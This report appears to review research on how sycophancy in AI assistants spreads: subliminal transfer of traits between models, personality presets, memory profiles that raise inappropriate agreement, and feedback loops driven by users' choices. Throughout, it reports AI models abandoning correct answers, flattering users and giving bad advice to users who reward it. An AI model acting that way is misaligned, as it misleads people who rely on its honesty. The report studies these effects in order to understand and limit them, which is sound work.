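Cloud and colleagues found that transfer depends on the teacher and student having the same or a closely matched starting model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why, and a simplified version is short. Suppose that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small step Δ from a starting point it shares with the student. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student learns to match those outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between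 the two steps is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and almost always moves toward it, whatever the prompts are about. The theorem assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't strictly cover the owl teacher, which only received an instruction. A company that builds successive assistants from one base model meets the condition that teacher and student share a starting point.

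Natural language can also carry such a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a favorite animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training student models on the paraphrases raised their preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and it could rise even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

Researchers seriously disagree about how robust this effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models it depends on LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small set of add-on weights instead of adjusting all of a model's weights. The effect faded when the add-on was the wrong size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

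The effect also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when given the prompt used in its training, but in only about 13% with no prompt. The rate before training was 9%. If this holds generally, keeping a preset's message attached to its text during training would prevent most of the effect from reaching users who did not choose that preset.

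The researchers got the owl result by fine-tuning a GPT model through OpenAI's service. Ibrahim and colleagues say that this service adjusts all the weights. If it does, subliminal learning can't be purely a product of LoRA. But Nief and colleagues say that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works, so this remains uncertain.

Training data more ordinary than numbers may be a bigger concern. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept risks of human harm in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both copies answered the same science and knowledge questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, trained other models on them, and gave those models workplace scenarios in which an efficient choice might hurt someone.

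Students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harm far more often. For Granite-4.1-8B, which comes from a different model family, the rates were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker and less regular when the teacher was a Mistral model. Tang and Yen studied attitudes to risk, not flattery, but their work shows that a disposition can pass between model families through answers that contain nothing wrong.

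*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy itself, as how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user merely objects. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is at odds with *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which gave preference training only a secondary role in the OLMo family, though tests of sycophancy differ a good deal.

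In the training pairs, preferred answers were on average no more agreeable than rejected ones, and when just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. But in about half of the data, a large Qwen model had written every preferred answer and a tiny one had written every rejected answer, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the original increase.

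The suspected loop could therefore operate even if no one rewards flattery. Suppose users prefer a new version of an assistant because it writes better code, and the company trains the next model on pairs of answers in which the new version usually beats the old one. If the new version is also more sycophantic, the next model may become more sycophantic too. The effect was weaker when many different models had written both the preferred and the rejected answers, as might be the case in a company's data. Blank and colleagues also tested only student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only on factual multiple-choice questions.

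### Could a company keep a personality separate?

The simplest way to protect other users is to write a preset purely as an instruction, as long as the company doesn't reuse the answers in training. But a company that wants a preset to work well has reasons to train the model for it, as OpenAI did with its Nerdy preset.

The wording of the instruction may then matter. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models learned to write insecure code while a prompt told them to be malicious and evil. Training on the same data without that prompt can make a model misbehave broadly, but these models rarely did so once the prompt was removed. Presumably the prompt already brought out the bad behavior, so training changed the model's ordinary character less. Similar prompts still brought the misbehavior back, and so to some degree did a prompt telling the model to write *secure* code.

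The Nerdy preset's message instructed the model to be playful, but the reward favored mentions of goblins, which the message didn't account for. If a Friendly preset's message calls for warmth while its reward also favors agreement, the message likewise doesn't account for the agreement. On this reasoning, an instruction to flatter the user would better confine the flattery to that preset, but companies are unlikely to advertise a preset for flattery.

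Zhao and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty to training whenever the model's answers under its default prompt drifted from the original model's. With this penalty, Qwen trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 61% of answers under that prompt and 4.5% under others, compared with 56% and 39% without it. They didn't report the same test for sycophancy, where it would be most useful.

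Separate add-on weights offer a stronger guarantee. LoRA freezes each of the original weight matrices, W₀, and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin B and A are, and α scales the addition. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an add-on of rank 8 has about 65,000 numbers, while the original has nearly 17 million. A company could load a Friendly add-on only for people who chose Friendly. For everyone else the calculation would use W₀ alone, so the training could not affect them directly.

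The add-on doesn't make the preset safer for the people who use it. Four of the five warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were LoRA models, and all five made more mistakes. Text written with an add-on can still end up in the shared model's training data. OpenAI hasn't published how it stores its presets, but the spread of goblin references during training suggests that Nerdy, at least, did not have its own weights.

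## Do personalized assistants flatter more?

In most published tests, personalized assistants flatter more, though the increase ranges from almost nothing to very large depending on the model. Researchers give an existing model a user's profile, some memories or an old conversation, without retraining it, and compare its answers with those it gives without this context. The results matter for link 3 because a company may later train its shared model on answers that an assistant wrote with a user's profile in its context.

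### A one-paragraph profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose grader checks whether the user was right, also ran a large test of personalization. They took 953 personas, invented people with invented conversation histories, and generated 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a persona's doubtful claim. Fourteen models answered the messages under 13 conditions. In the baseline condition, the model saw only the message. In the others, it first saw a one-paragraph profile, a long conversation or both.

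Placing the persona's own profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Baseline rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

A profile of a different persona made little difference, so the models weren't reacting merely to the presence of a profile. If Ruth's profile includes her longtime dream of a second bakery, a model can infer which answer she is hoping for, which it couldn't do from a retired sailor's profile. In a real product, the assistant normally sees the user's own profile, the kind that raised agreement.

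Some of the extra agreement may have been reasonable. A profile can make a personal claim more believable, but the researchers had labeled each claim's validity in advance. A profile wouldn't excuse agreement with plainly false claims.

The profile's effect weakened when other text separated it from the message. With 32,000 tokens (word fragments, about 24,000 English words in total) of unrelated science and coding questions in between, inappropriate agreement was 2.42 points above the baseline. The unrelated text alone lowered agreement by 1.45 points, so the profile still added 3.87. Conversation in a persona's voice raised agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points without any profile, even when it came from a different persona. Since assistants usually insert memories at the start of a conversation, the effect may be strongest on a user's first question.

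The user's attitude mattered more than the profile. Without any personalization, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. The stakes of the conversation barely changed the profile's effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often real assistants behave this way. Real memories may be sparse or wrong, and most real messages aren't written to provoke flattery.

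### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people's histories instead. Thirty-eight students in the United States used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, again choosing cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

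Each model answered with no context, with a student's chat history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
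| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

GPT 5.1 used a memory profile without becoming measurably more sycophantic, at least on these ten quarrels. Llama's result is less reliable than the others because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of long histories that made the model produce gibberish.

Both studies found that profiles often increase agreement, but they suggest different reasons. The students' profiles had little to do with the quarrels, like the mismatched profiles that had almost no effect in the first study. How well a model understood a student's personality also made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied each memory profile, may matter more than the profile's contents. Even unrelated synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in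 GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, whereas unrelated text slightly reduced it in the first study.

The content did matter for politics. Students rated how closely explanations of government policy matched their own views, without knowing which ones the model had written with access to their history. That access alone had no clear effect, but when the history let a model guess a student's politics very accurately, the student rated the explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale. Personalization of this kind would make the answers people receive less homogeneous.

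### What a memory leaves out

In three of the five models, a memory profile raised sycophancy more than the full history it came from, even though the profile contains less information about the user.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, offer a convincing explanation. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked a model a question on which that misconception leads to the wrong answer. The model saw either the whole conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. The researchers counted how often the model switched from an originally correct answer to the user's wrong one.

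On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation. When given notes from the memory systems Zep, MemOS and Mem0, it switched 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time, respectively. The rates were much lower on science and medicine questions, at 1.1% with the conversation and at most 3.7% with notes.

The notes tend to keep what the user believed and lose the correction. Suppose an assistant had warned Ruth that her first-week figure was too hopeful. A memory system might store only "expects the second shop to be full from the first week", and the next conversation would start from that belief. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had earlier supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user explicitly accepted the correction.

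Accurate notes helped just as strongly. When the user's stored belief was correct, it turned 72% to 87% of a model's wrong answers on moral questions into right ones. Memory seems to make models follow the user whether the user is right or wrong.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with other models and memory methods. It scored resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100, using questions written to invite agreement. On false factual statements, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. The headline result, a drop of 26.2% to 61.1%, also covers irrelevant and repetitive personal remarks, so it doesn't measure flattery alone.

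Hu and colleagues also examined attention, a rough measure of how much a model draws on each part of its input. After adjusting for length, they found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems often retrieved notes unrelated to the question, and the models then worked those notes into their answers.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming figure in this literature in *PersistBench*, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on tests of sycophancy caused by memory. The figure needs particular caution because they searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones for the tests. It shows that almost every model can be made to answer sycophantically, not that 97% of ordinary answers are sycophantic.

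In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. This was weak reassurance, because OpenAI had not been testing for sycophancy before releases. The later studies found increases in most of the models they tested. However, none of them tested ChatGPT's own memory feature, which outside researchers can't study directly through OpenAI's API. They also didn't vary personality presets, so it is still unknown how much a preset such as Friendly adds to the effect of a memory profile.

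### When an answer outlives its profile

Suppose Ruth's assistant praises her budget partly because her profile shows how much she wants the second shop. The company later uses the exchange as a supervised fine-tuning example. What the next model learns should depend on whether the profile is still attached to it, as with a preset's message.

If the developer has removed the profile, the new model sees a question and an agreeable answer, with nothing to explain the agreement. A model that imitates such examples perfectly will learn the average of the old model's behavior across the profiles:

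P_new(answer | question) = Σ P(profile | question) × P_old(answer | question, profile)

The sum runs over all the profiles that accompanied the question, with "no profile" counted as one of them. Say that the old model agrees inappropriately 20% of the time without a profile and 27% of the time with one, and that 80% of the logged answers had a profile. The new model's rate for a user it knows nothing about is then

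0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 20% = 25.6%

Agreement that used to require a profile has mostly become the default. If a profile still adds 7 points to the new model's rate, people with profiles will now get inappropriate agreement about 33% of the time. (The starting rates are invented, though the 7-point gap is close to the measured average.)

The wording of a question can also give the new model some of the information that the missing profile would have provided. People who ask whether their business plan is brilliant may differ from people who ask what is wrong with it, and the model could learn to be especially agreeable with the first group without seeing anything else about them.

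If the developer keeps the profile attached, the model can learn to agree more with certain users. In the example, the default rate would stay near 20% and the rate for users with profiles near 27%. This protects people without profiles but not Ruth, and it resembles the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment that gave bad advice only to users who rewarded it. The higher rate may also partly carry over to people without profiles, since Zhao and colleagues found that trained agreement spread easily to other prompts.

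All of this is an inference from how imitation works. Companies may filter or rewrite logged answers before using them, in which case the calculation no longer applies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains whether a profile stays attached to the answers it influenced.

### The closest experiments

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on personalized logs and then measures its sycophancy, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could train one copy of a model on logged answers with the profiles attached, another on the same answers with the profiles removed, and a third on answers written without profiles, then give all three the same sycophancy test.

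The closest evidence on lost context comes from a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. They trained a small Gemma model on the kind of examples Zhao and colleagues used, in which the user's arithmetic is always right, and it too learned to confirm wrong answers. In another version of the training, they kept the same answers but added a statement to each example that the user was correct. When tested without that statement, the model trained this way was usually less sycophantic than the one trained on the original examples.

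The wording made a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user reduced the amount of praise, but they generally failed to reduce sycophancy, and some increased it. If this holds for larger models, keeping a Friendly preset's message attached could stop its gushing tone from spreading but do little about its tendency to agree. A memory profile might be an even weaker label, because it describes the user without telling the model to agree.

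Other researchers have trained models on real conversations but did not check for flattery in their main results. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) summarized users' tastes from their ChatGPT histories and included each summary in training. In tests without the summaries, the trained model's answers still fit the user's tastes better than ChatGPT's original ones in 61.0% of comparisons. The figure was 52.7% for a model trained on the same questions with a reward that ignored those tastes. Supplying the summaries raised the first model's score by only 1.3 points.

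So what the model learned with the context attached also carried over to conversations without it. This is not direct evidence about flattery, because fitting someone's tastes can mean giving them more statistics or shorter answers. The model could also pick up some of those tastes from the conversation in progress. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) likewise kept inferred preferences in the model's context during training and measured how well answers suited the user.

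A method from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, removes context on purpose. After a user replies to an answer, the model rereads its answer with that reply in view, and each word gets a score:

score = log [P(word | conversation, user's reply) / P(word | conversation)]

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely in conversations where the user hasn't replied yet. If a user writes "I said YES or NO only", the model learns to leave out the explanation next time. A Qwen3-8B model trained this way on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations improved on every reported benchmark.

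The same procedure could teach a model to flatter. If Ruth answers a warning with "No, the first-week figure is fine", a model given her reply may assign the warning a lower probability, and training would then make such warnings rarer for the next baker too. The benchmarks covered instruction-following, writing, reasoning and knowledge, so a model could improve on all of them while giving fewer warnings.

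Persona-related data used to train open models may also encourage flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with a user's opinion, then measured how strongly different training datasets activated it. Persona-related datasets used for supervised fine-tuning tended to score higher than others. But the highest-scoring datasets also contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect tone. The paper also did not test whether a model retrained without those datasets flattered less.

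## What does repeated training on selected outputs do?

In theory, repeated training on selected outputs can turn a mild preference into nearly uniform behavior. If people choose agreeable answers over frank ones 60% of the time, and each new model is trained only on the chosen answers, agreeable answers can grow from 50% to 98% of the total within ten rounds. Whether this happens to a real assistant depends on what else is in its training data, how strongly users disagree, and whether each model starts from the one before it. Models trained on earlier models' outputs can also lose variety without any selection.

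### Faithful and unfaithful models

When a model's outputs enter the next round of training data, they can do a lot of harm if the model exaggerates the proportions in its current data, but they do little if it copies them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) illustrates this with a program that tags photos. Some people tag their photos by hand before posting them, others let the program do it, and the developer later collects all the photos to train the next version.

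Suppose that two-thirds of the pictures of female health workers are tagged "nurse", the rest are tagged "doctor", and nothing in the pictures shows which is right. A program that always chooses the likelier tag will tag every new picture "nurse". If its output doubles the size of the dataset, the share of "nurse" tags rises from 67% to 83%. A program that chooses tags at random, in the proportions it has learned, keeps the share at 67%. But random choice gets only 56% of the new tags right, while always choosing "nurse" gets 67% right, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will pick the program that distorts the data.

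Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the bias in a model's outputs stays close to the bias in its training data. Let δ be the largest gap between the two. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the model's bias can then never move further from that of the original human data than

(m + k)/m × δ

no matter how many rounds follow. If δ is 1 percentage point and the model labels three examples for every human one, the limit is 4 points. Without any new human examples there is no limit. The theorem also assumes that the inputs stay the same, which for a chatbot would mean that people keep asking the same kinds of questions.

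In one experiment, a language model continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and its continuations went into the next round's training data. Toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds. They grew much less when the model sampled its words at random than when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation.

Training on preferences is designed to make a model unfaithful to the proportions in its data. In the earlier example of a 60% preference for warm answers, a single run of reinforcement learning produced a model that was warm 98% of the time. Here δ is at least 38 points, and with equal amounts of human and model data the theorem allows a drift of 76 points, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

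### Losing rare views by chance

Even a model that reproduces the patterns in its training data exactly loses some information in each round, because it learns from a limited sample. A view that appears once in a thousand texts, for example, has a 37% chance of being absent from the next thousand.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this loss of rare content early model collapse. In late collapse, the model's outputs barely resemble the original data and have often lost most of their variety. The researchers trace both stages to errors that build up over generations of models. These errors come from limited samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and training that doesn't find the best fit.

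In the simplest case, where the only errors come from sampling, one answer eventually remains. Each answer's probability of being the one that remains equals its original share. An assistant that starts out frank half the time and agreeable the other half is therefore equally likely to end up always frank or always agreeable.

Chance takes much longer to remove common answers. With M texts in each round, the probability that two randomly chosen texts give different answers shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/M. With a million texts, that probability would take nearly 700,000 rounds to halve. So although chance can remove a rare opinion in a few rounds, it can't explain why one common kind of answer would overtake another over a few model releases.

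Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m, by fine-tuning each generation on text from the previous one. Later models became worse at predicting real text when none of the original data was kept, but only slightly worse when each round included 10% of it. The text was generated with beam search, the method Taori and Hashimoto found less stable, so some of the decline may come from that choice.

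### Does it help to keep the old data?

Companies rarely throw away their old training data, so an experiment in which each generation's text replaces the last is unrealistic. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set. The models' error on real test stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

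They proved a version of this result for linear regression, a far simpler kind of model. Each batch of model-made data carries some random noise. If each batch replaces all earlier data, its noise passes on in full, and the squared error grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, without limit. If the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so it shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

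Accumulation was better at limiting average error than at preserving variety. In a series of face-generating models, the later ones still produced both men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. The loss of glasses would barely affect an average error score, and the loss of a minority opinion might not show up in it either.

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which a model's error doubled over five rounds and then leveled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios mostly depend on unrealistic conditions,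 such as deleting old data, but that the loss of rare content is a real threat.

More recent papers have not settled the matter. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and lists accumulation and a high proportion of real data as remedies. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. Another paper called *Position* (2026) accepts that models can stabilize after some generations but still treats collapse as a threat to communities with few language resources.

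*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that a company trains only one series of models, so a theorem about the average outcome across many series is little help in predicting whether that one will lose a particular view.

The collapse experiments described so far trained models on outputs without anyone picking the better ones and discarding the rest. Users' choices add this selection, which changes models much faster than chance does.

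### How selection changes the calculation

People who use the image generator Midjourney typically get four pictures per request and ask for a larger version of the one they like. Some of these chosen pictures ended up in JourneyDB, a public dataset that developers can train on. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each new model learns only from pictures or answers that people chose this way.

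Suppose that a user sees K answers from the current model. Each answer x has a reward r(x) and a weight e^r(x), and the user's chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all K answers. (With two answers, this is the usual formula for reward models.) If the model gives answer x with probability p(x), then x appears K × p(x) times on average. When K is large, the total weight is close to K times the average weight, written E[e^r]. The chance that the chosen answer is x is therefore

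K × p(x) × e^r(x) / (K × E[e^r])

The K cancels. A new model that learns to reproduce the chosen answers perfectly will have

p_new(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / E[e^r]

Each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by its weight, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Training the model to copy the chosen answers is enough to cause this, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

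To see what happens to the average weight, we can average e^r over the new model's answers:

E_new[e^r] = E[e^2r] / E[e^r] = E[e^r] + Var[e^r] / E[e^r]

Var is the variance, which measures how much the weights differ. It can't be negative, so the average never falls, and the average keeps rising until all the remaining answers have the same weight. Ferbach and colleagues proved that in the long run only the answers with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to each other as at the start. Differences in reward therefore disappear, but the variety of answers left depends on how many tie for the highest reward. For example, a hundred different compliments could all survive if users liked them equally.

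Each round multiplies the original probability by another factor of e^r, so after t rounds it has been multiplied by e^(t × r). This is the formula for a single run of preference training with β = 1/t, so ten cautious rounds with β = 1 have the same effect as one aggressive run with β = 0.1. In the earlier example, where agreeable answers won 55% of the votes, one run with β = 1 raised their share only from 30% to 34%. Ten such runs would raise it to 76%, as long as each run measures drift from the latest model instead of the original one. A developer who checked every update could therefore find only small changes and still end up with a very different assistant.

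### Frank answers against agreeable ones

Suppose an assistant gives two kinds of answer to people with business plans like Ruth's. Half are frank, with a weight of 1, and half are agreeable, with a weight of 1.5, so an agreeable answer beats a frank one 60% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.5. After five rounds the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so 88% of answers are agreeable. After ten rounds the odds are about 58 to 1, and 98% are agreeable.

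The table compares this with what happens if users choose from pairs of answers, or if the company mixes other data into each round.

| Rounds | Chosen answers only | Chosen from pairs | Added to all earlier data | One-tenth original mix | Half original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 55% | 59% | 55% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% | 64% | 80% | 59% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 69% | 86% | 59% |
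| Long run | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 59% |

Choosing from pairs slows the process because users often see two answers of the same kind and have no real choice. Ferbach and colleagues point out that a small K, the number of answers users choose from, slows the process in general, since one round can multiply an answer's probability by at most K. K is 2 in a chatbot's side-by-side comparisons.

The fourth column is the most relevant to the debate about model collapse. Accumulating data keeps random errors bounded, but it only slows the shift caused by selection. After ten rounds, the original data make up one-eleventh of the total, and every new batch is more agreeable than the average of the earlier ones. The share of agreeable answers passes 80% within a hundred rounds and keeps rising slowly.

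What stops it is a fixed proportion of reference data in every round. If half of the data always comes from the original mix, the share of agreeable answers after each round is

p_new = ½ × 50% + ½ × 1.5p / (1.5p + 1 − p)

and it settles where p_new equals p, at about 59%. Selection still has an effect, but each round pulls the model back as much as the users push it forward. With one-tenth original data, the balance lies at 87%.

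Reference data keeps a model near the data's own mix of answers, good or bad. If the original answers were already 80% agreeable, using them for half of each round would keep the agreeable share at about 85%. Ferbach and colleagues' theorems also cover the case where the first model's own outputs serve as the reference data. Using those outputs would keep the loop stable but would not make the assistant more honest than it was at the start.

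Their theorem limiting drift applies only to loops with a lot of reference data. If users choose among four options, selected outputs must make up less than a quarter of each round's training data. The example shows that a loop with a larger share can still be stable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on small pictures from ten classes, such as planes, cars and frogs. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 pictures and was trained on 2,500 of them chosen by a selection rule. When the rule favored planes, the model ended up producing almost only planes. In another test, the rule favored any picture that an image classifier could identify with confidence, whatever its class. The number of pictures in each class still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When the researchers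 mixed real pictures into each round, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose somewhat before leveling off.

A company could run into the same problem by rewarding answers that users rate "helpful". If agreeable answers get that rating slightly more often, they will become more common even though agreement isn't part of the rule.

### Two groups with opposite tastes

Real users don't all share one reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied what happens when two groups with different tastes take turns choosing. If a fraction q of the choices comes from the first group, with reward r₁, and the rest from the second, with reward r₂, the update becomes

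p_new(x) = p(x) × [q × e^r₁(x) / E[e^r₁] + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x) / E[e^r₂]]

Suppose that 70% of users prefer agreeable answers and 30% prefer frank ones. Each group gives its favorite a weight of w and the other answer a weight of 1. Solving for the point where the shares stop changing gives the majority's answer a long-run share of

q + (2q − 1)/(w − 1)

or 100% if the formula gives more than that.

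| Weight of each group's favorite | Favorite wins a direct comparison | Long-run share of the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

With a weight of 1.5, frank answers eventually disappear, even though nearly a third of all choices come from people who prefer them. Agreeable answers reach 80% after ten rounds and 99% only after several dozen. With a weight of 10, frank answers remain at about a quarter of the total.

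Falahati and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call leakage, in which a group's choices partly reinforce the other group's favorite. If 90% of answers are already agreeable, people who like frank answers see mostly agreeable ones when their turn comes to choose. If their preference is mild, they choose a frank answer only 14% of the time, which isn't enough to offset the majority's choices. If it is strong, they choose one 53% of the time, and frank answers recover.

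The paper measures leakage by κ, which in this example is 1/w. Neither favorite can disappear if q lies between κ and 1 − κ. With a weight of 10, κ is 0.1, and 0.7 lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With a weight of 1.5, κ is 0.67 and the condition fails. The condition is a little stricter than necessary, since a weight of 3 also fails it but the minority's answer still keeps 10%. In this two-answer case, the exact requirement for both answers to survive is that each group prefers its favorite in a direct comparison at a rate above the majority's share of the votes, which here is 70%.

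Diverse raters therefore protect variety only if their tastes differ strongly or the groups with different tastes are close to equal in size. The public preference data gives little reason for optimism, because the more agreeable answer won only about 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. But that average could hide one group that strongly prefers agreement and another that strongly dislikes it, and the published figures don't separate them.

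How a company combines the votes may matter even more. The result depends on each group choosing its own favorites from the model's answers. This happens on the text route, where the company copies the answers that individual users liked. On the reward route, a company usually fits one reward model to everybody's votes. With a weight of 10, the agreeable answer wins 66% of the pooled votes, and the reward model represents this as a mild preference that everyone shares. If the two kinds of answer start out equally common, ten rounds of training with that reward model raise the agreeable kind to 99.9% of answers, although 30% of users strongly dislike it.

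Experiments by Falahati and colleagues broadly support the theory. The researchers repeated the picture experiment with two rules, each favoring a different class. With an even split between the rules, the final model kept about as much variety as three equally common classes would have. With a 70–30 split, it produced almost only one class. Five rules in equal proportions preserved more variety than two.

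They also ran the loop on a language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for 30 rounds. In each round the model wrote 500 answers, one automated scorer rated helpfulness and another rated safety, and the model learned from the selected answers. Selecting only for helpfulness made it less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Alternating between the two kept both at competitive levels and preserved more varied wording: about 60% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single scorer. All versions still became worse at predicting ordinary text, though the alternating version declined least. This is the closest test so far to repeated training of a chatbot, but neither scorer represented a real user's tastes.

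### Determined minorities and company filters

Strong preferences that preserve a harmless minority view can also preserve a harmful one. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that hires people to choose bad answers on a rival's platform. Whether the rival's model keeps improving depends on the covariance between the honest users' weights and the saboteurs' weights. The average reward still rises if both sets of weights tend to be high for the same answers, but this is no longer guaranteed if the saboteurs favor answers that honest users dislike. They also show that mixing in real data is not a sufficient defense.

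Mathematically, saboteurs are another group of raters. Suppose that 90% of users mildly prefer good answers, with a weight of 1.5, and 10% strongly prefer bad ones, with a weight of 10. Bad answers then settle at 20% of the total, twice the saboteurs' share of the votes. If the saboteurs' preference were as mild as everyone else's, bad answers would disappear. A small group of devoted users who always choose the most flattering answer would have the same influence without any malice.

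The company also selects outputs when it filters its models' training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which a company filters a model's outputs, trains on them, and then lets the public choose among the new model's answers. If the company and the public share some favorites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, the company's favorites survive and the public only chooses among those. The paper also proves that when the two sides' favorites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve what each side alone likes best, give both equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point.

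Whether a company that opposes flattery can overrule its users depends on how the loop combines its selection with theirs, although this account implies that it always can. If each round multiplied an answer's probability by the company's weight and the users' weight, the answer with the highest product of the two weights would become the most common. A company that favored frank answers by 3 to 1 would then overrule users who favored agreeable ones by 1.5 to 1, but one that favored frank answers by only 1.2 to 1 would not, however clearly its published rules condemned flattery.

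### When companies train on each other's outputs

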